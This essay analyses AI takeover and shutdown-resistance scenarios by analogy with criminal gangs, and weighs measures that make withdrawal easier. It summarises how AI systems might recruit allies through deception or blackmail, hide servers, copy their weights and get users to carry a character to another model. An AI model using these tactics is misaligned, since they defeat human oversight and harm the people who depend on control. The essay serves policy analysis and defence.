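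In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky assumes that AI systems with roughly human abilities are coordinating against humanity, and asks why people could not just unplug them. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. But if most of the servers were in a few places, people could attack them or shut them down, so the systems would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", where they could run safely.

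Karnofsky thinks AI systems "might recruit human allies" to rent the property and servers for a headquarters. He lists several ways to recruit them, including deception, blackmail and sincere promises of better treatment once AI systems are in charge. Because the headquarters would officially belong to a person, the authorities would struggle to notice it. It might later gain enough weapons and supporters that governments would hesitate to attack it.

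The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a similar concern. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, he counts social manipulation among the abilities that would matter most to an AI system trying to take control. The system could manipulate people to escape human control and gain support.

Karnofsky calls his account of how AI systems might avoid shutdown speculative. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he leaves out geopolitics and the messiness of real events. But geopolitics could hinder or help such systems. Rival governments would have reason to watch each other's data centres, but one might shelter a system that harmed its enemies.

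### Institutions that cannot refuse

The second argument does not depend on the AI system being hostile. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to draw people and institutions into relying on AI, because those who hold out eventually lose their place to those who don't. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and states face the same pressure from their rivals. Individuals turn to chatbots partly because other people cannot offer limitless patience and affection.

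They also worry about what happens when institutions no longer need people. Governments that live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens because they do not depend on taxes. Gangs behave similarly when bribes to the police make residents less useful to them, as in Barnes's account of Maré. If an AI system or its owner needed users' protection, it would have a reason to treat them well, but only while it needed them.

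*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. During a long pause, institutions would have time to build alternatives, but they would still depend on the systems they already used.

Newer versions of this argument focus on the politics of switching AI off. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists public support for AI and dependence on it among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI. He expects the losses from restraint to be more visible than the benefits, because people would notice immediately what they had to give up. He rates dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, but adds that job losses or criminal misuse could turn the public against it.

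*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same problem inside a single organisation. A hospital or bank might keep the legal right and the physical means to stop an AI system, but be unable to use them because it has no workable alternative to it.

### The sceptics' reply

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool that people can keep under control. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They give little weight to existing tests of persuasion because participants give up so little. In one test, the largest sacrifice was giving a £20 bonus to charity.

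Even if they are right, this is only a partial answer, because the criminal cases suggest that protectors rarely have to act against their own interests. A resident who says nothing about the combo that recovered her stolen motorbike probably thinks the combo makes her better off. Persuasion may also matter more when it reaches many people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues this, noting that AI companies can reach almost a billion people through their chat interfaces. At that scale, even a small advantage in persuasion could produce many helpers.

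Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to give an AI system important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations could also monitor systems, limit what each one can reach, and install automatic cut-offs. These measures are good defences against systems that misbehave early or openly, but they do little about dependence, because people rely most on systems that have worked well for years.

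Narayanan (2026), one of the sceptics, has since argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the "normal technology" view holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. In a separate note, Narayanan writes that humans stay in control because AI research needs people at many points, and that full self-improvement without them could end that control. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

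Comparing AI systems to gangs is also a problem in itself. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that language about rogue minds misdirects public concern and harms policy. A combo's leaders keep order because it protects their income, whereas with most AI systems today, a company makes the equivalent decisions and earns the money. The comparison is therefore safest when it concerns the people who protect gangs or AI systems, since their reasons do not depend on whether the system has reasons of its own.

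### From service to dependence

The criminal evidence strongly supports the view that people will use a service without trusting its provider. Many residents of Medellín took their problems to the combos despite having little trust in them. The combos had their biggest advantage over the state in collecting informal debts, where the state offered least. AI companies may likewise do best where people have few alternatives, since lonely people often have nobody else to talk to late at night.

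The evidence also supports the idea that people depend on gangs, in the limited sense that they rely on the order gangs keep. But the border study found no clear increase in loyalty where combos governed more, so there is little reason to assume that people will become more devoted to an AI system the more useful it is.

Attachment to chatbots is different because a chatbot talks to each user in private, perhaps for hours a day, which no gang leader does. Gangs are therefore a poor guide to this attachment, and posts by GPT-4o's users are better evidence.

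How much someone loses when a service ends depends on what else is available. Let v be the value of the system to a user, a the value of the best alternative and k the cost of switching to it. Her loss is then

S = v − (a − k)

If v is 100, a is 90 and k is 30, she loses 40. The alternative is nearly as good, so most of her loss comes from the trouble of moving. A resident of a gang's territory often has no alternative except the state, whereas a chatbot user can choose among several companies. This should keep S low for ordinary uses. S may still be high for someone who valued one particular character, such as the user Lai quotes as saying the new model was "seriously like meeting a new person."

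For organisations, k may be the larger problem. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes what changing AI providers can involve, including retraining and testing models, rebuilding engineering workflows and retraining staff. These costs can deter even rich organisations. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) adds that AI agents can make it hard for an organisation to change how it makes software, as well as the software it already has. If the agents disappeared, its programs might keep running while its staff struggled to change them.

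Staff can also forget how to do the work. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which human skill collapses once AI passes a certain level of ability, and a society that delegated a skill for ten years would need centuries of practice to recover it. That recovery time comes from the model's assumptions and is hard to believe for most skills, since people can learn a trade in a few years if teachers or good records survive. The weaker claim that people lose skills faster than they regain them is much easier to accept.

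### Silence without fear

Residents of gang territory stay silent for several reasons, and an AI system may lack the most powerful one. By the informing rule, a resident speaks up if

p(B − S) > rC

If an AI system has no means of reprisal, the expected harm from reprisal, rC, is close to zero. A user would then stay silent only if what she would lose, S, was at least as great as what she would gain from the system's removal, B. In the earlier example B was 100, so the system's services would have to be worth at least 100 to her.

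That bar may be lower than it looks, because B may be tiny. Someone who lives beside a drug corner has a lot to gain if the gang leaves. The danger from an AI system might be spread across the whole population, and many of its users would not believe the danger was real. A user who puts B at 1 has no reason to report a system that is worth 2 to her. Millions of users with this mild preference could protect a system that hardly any of them loved.

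rC is not always zero either. Karnofsky includes blackmail among the methods an AI system might use, and a system that held someone's private conversations could threaten to publish them. People might also fear its human supporters, or fear prosecution for having used it. An employee who reports that her company is secretly running a banned model risks her job. The tips to Rio's anonymous hotline strongly suggest that such fears matter.

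Active help is harder to predict. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* reports that chatbots often guided users in setting up the same character with another company's model. This is the closest thing so far to a system arranging its own move to another model, although the users may have asked first. *Persona Parasitology* compares the underlying pattern to a virus that has "no independent capacity to move or act". On that view, the character survives a model's retirement only if people carry it elsewhere.

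### What protection costs the enforcer

Residents make it harder to enforce the law against a gang when they stay silent or build barricades like those in Tivoli Gardens. But Coke's most useful protector was the prime minister, and one official who needs a group can do more for it than many grateful residents can.

This gives some support to Kulveit and Barnett's worry about institutions. If a ministry or an army depended on an AI system, officials there could block its withdrawal without breaking any law, and they might believe they were protecting the public. It gives weaker support to the idea that ordinary users could block a withdrawal, since El Salvador's police broke the gangs without needing neighbours to testify.

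A government that knows which data centre runs a system also doesn't need witnesses. Barnett notes that most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres and that a handful of factories make almost all the advanced chips. A gang's territory has thousands of homes where members can hide, and police who enter may come under fire. On this comparison, AI systems are much easier to remove than gangs. Barnett warns that this advantage may shrink, because smugglers are moving chips and the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly.

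In other ways AI systems are better placed than gangs. A typical combo rules a few square blocks, while one AI system can serve people in every country. Its users can also defend it openly. A politician would usually rather not campaign as a friend of the local gang, but could win votes by promising to save a popular AI system. Users can also sue, and a court might delay a withdrawal while it heard the case. These are ordinary democratic rights, and a government that treated everyone who used them as a threat would itself do harm.

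### Three cases

How much any of this matters depends on where the system runs.

| | Hosted system that its company wants to retire | Open-weight model on people's own computers | Unauthorised agent with willing customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could shield it | Subscribers, business customers, staff, politicians | Anyone with a copy | Whoever rents its servers, customers, careless hosting firms |
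| Lawful acts | Petitions, cancelled subscriptions, lawsuits, votes | Keeping and sharing copies, unless a law forbids it | Silence, where the law does not require a report |
| Unlawful acts | Threats to staff, theft of the weights | Keeping or sharing copies after a ban | Renting servers under a false name, hiding copies from police |
| Who could switch it off | The company, its cloud provider, or a state acting through them | Each owner, but only that owner's copy | Hosting firms or police, if they find every copy |

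Users of a hosted system cannot hide it, so they can only make withdrawing it costly for the company, as GPT-4o's users did in August 2025.

A government can act even faster. On 12 June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). According to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models marks a reversal*, the company disabled the models worldwide rather than try to sort users by nationality on a shared service. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that it did so within hours.

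The episode shows that an order can easily end a hosted service if the company complies. It is weaker evidence about the effect of customers' dependence, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days earlier and few customers could have built much on it. A company might instead side with its users against the state. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and perhaps to use their own systems to sway public opinion. They would have lawyers, money and a way to reach every customer directly.

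Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. Barnett estimates that the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. A model may take 10,000 or more specialised chips to train, but only a few to run. If 10,000 people had downloaded a model and 99% of them deleted it after a government ban, a hundred copies would remain. Each of those could be copied ten thousand times, whereas a combo would probably not survive the arrest of 99% of its members.

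People can protect a downloadable model without any loyalty to it, because a copy forgotten on an old drive still survives. In the informing rule, the chance that a tip works, p, falls almost to zero, since a tip removes one copy and leaves the others in circulation, so even a resident who hated the system would have little reason to report her neighbour. Authorities could still ask websites to remove the download and cloud companies to refuse to run the model, which would stop most casual users.

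Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Barnett about whether this is bad. They want powerful AI to be widely available, so that no single company or government controls it and defenders can use it too. But they accept that the same policy would be dangerous if they are wrong about superintelligence. Barnett thinks releasing a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. If a model is merely popular and outdated, it hardly matters whether copies survive.

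The closest parallel to a gang is an AI agent that runs without its maker's permission and sells something useful, such as cheap legal advice or a companion with no restrictions. Someone would have to pay for its servers, though Barnett describes systems that could one day acquire their own computing power, copy their weights to new machines and adapt to attempts to shut them down. He cites a RAND report that considers measures as extreme as an electromagnetic pulse or shutting down the global internet, and even these might fail.

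A less capable agent would need people like Karnofsky's allies, and its popularity could then be a weakness. Suppose that each person who knows where an agent runs has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each person independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of informing, the chance of at least one informer would be about 18% among 200 people and over 99% among 5,000. A system with millions of customers would almost certainly have informers among them.

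But a customer may see only a web address and perhaps a payment account, whereas a gang's neighbour sees which house the rifles go into. If three people know where the servers are, the chance of a report is only 0.3%, however many customers there are. The agent would then depend on a few well-paid or devoted helpers, much as a gang depends on the people who hide its leader. Investigators might do better to follow the payments than to ask customers.

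### Measures that could make withdrawal easier

One lesson of the gang cases, above all of Rocinha after its drug boss's arrest, is to have a replacement ready. A good alternative raises the value of a in the formula for S, and so lowers what users lose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, staff who keep their skills, and transitions tested in advance. *The enrichment paradox* suggests doing a fifth of tasks without AI. In its model, when AI is highly capable, this preserves 92% more skill than having no such rule. That exact figure should not guide policy, but a hospital could drill for an AI failure as it does for a power cut.

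The best replacement to offer people during a halt to AI development may be the system they already have. Barnett's proposed regime would ban training larger models but let people keep using existing ones that are not dangerous. Users would lose only improvements they had never seen, and few people would go to court over those.

The strongest evidence against relying on replacements comes from Medellín, where a randomised programme of better city services did not reduce the combos' activity. But the city left the combos in place, so the experiment tested only half of what withdrawing an AI system would involve. A replacement may also fail to satisfy the people who object most, because a better model would not replace the companion they had lost. And if everyone moves to one successor, the next withdrawal will be harder.

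Portable data would make moving easier by lowering k. In the earlier example, cutting k from 30 to 5 reduces the user's loss from 40 to 15. If she expected to gain 25 from the system's removal, she would now accept it instead of opposing it. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* cites research on cloud computing that identifies poor portability and proprietary interfaces as essential causes of dependence on one supplier. As a small piece of evidence about companions, some Soulmate users rebuilt theirs on another service.

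That same ability is a drawback when the character itself is the problem. The "spores" in Lopez's study are portable data that let users bring back a character that had harmed them. A company could let people take their documents and conversations without helping them reproduce the model's behaviour, but a determined user can rebuild much of it from the conversations. Portability therefore suits a routine retirement better than the removal of something dangerous.

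Notice periods have a similar limit. Organisations need time to move their work, and OpenAI's sudden removal of GPT-4o failed while the one it announced two weeks ahead succeeded, though these are only two cases and the second affected far fewer people. Notice may also do less for people who are grieving. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) finds the most intense distress among users who gave their companion a name and spoke of it as a partner or relative. Some of those who saw a change of model as a permanent death kept trying to repair it. Longer notice could give users more time to say goodbye, or it could prolong attempts that cannot work.

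Advance notice also helps anyone who wants to resist. Rio announced its favela occupations beforehand, which may have avoided some gunfights but also gave traffickers time to move. A company can give months of notice before it retires a safe but outdated model, but even a day's notice would let an unauthorised agent's helpers copy it.

Anonymous reporting has the best record of any measure against gangs. It works by reducing the informant's chance of being discovered, so it would add little where users have nothing to fear. It would matter more for an employee who knows that her company has kept a banned model, or for the man who rented the servers and now wants to get out. He would probably also need a promise of leniency, because he has broken the law himself. Barnett recommends protecting whistleblowers and requiring AI companies to report incidents.

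A hotline needs competent staff whom callers trust, and some people in Rio did not trust the police. Many tips about AI systems would come from rivals or from people who mistook an ordinary chatbot for an escaped one. Investigators would need enough technical skill to tell the two apart, and the power to act on a server in another country before its owner moved the escaped copy.
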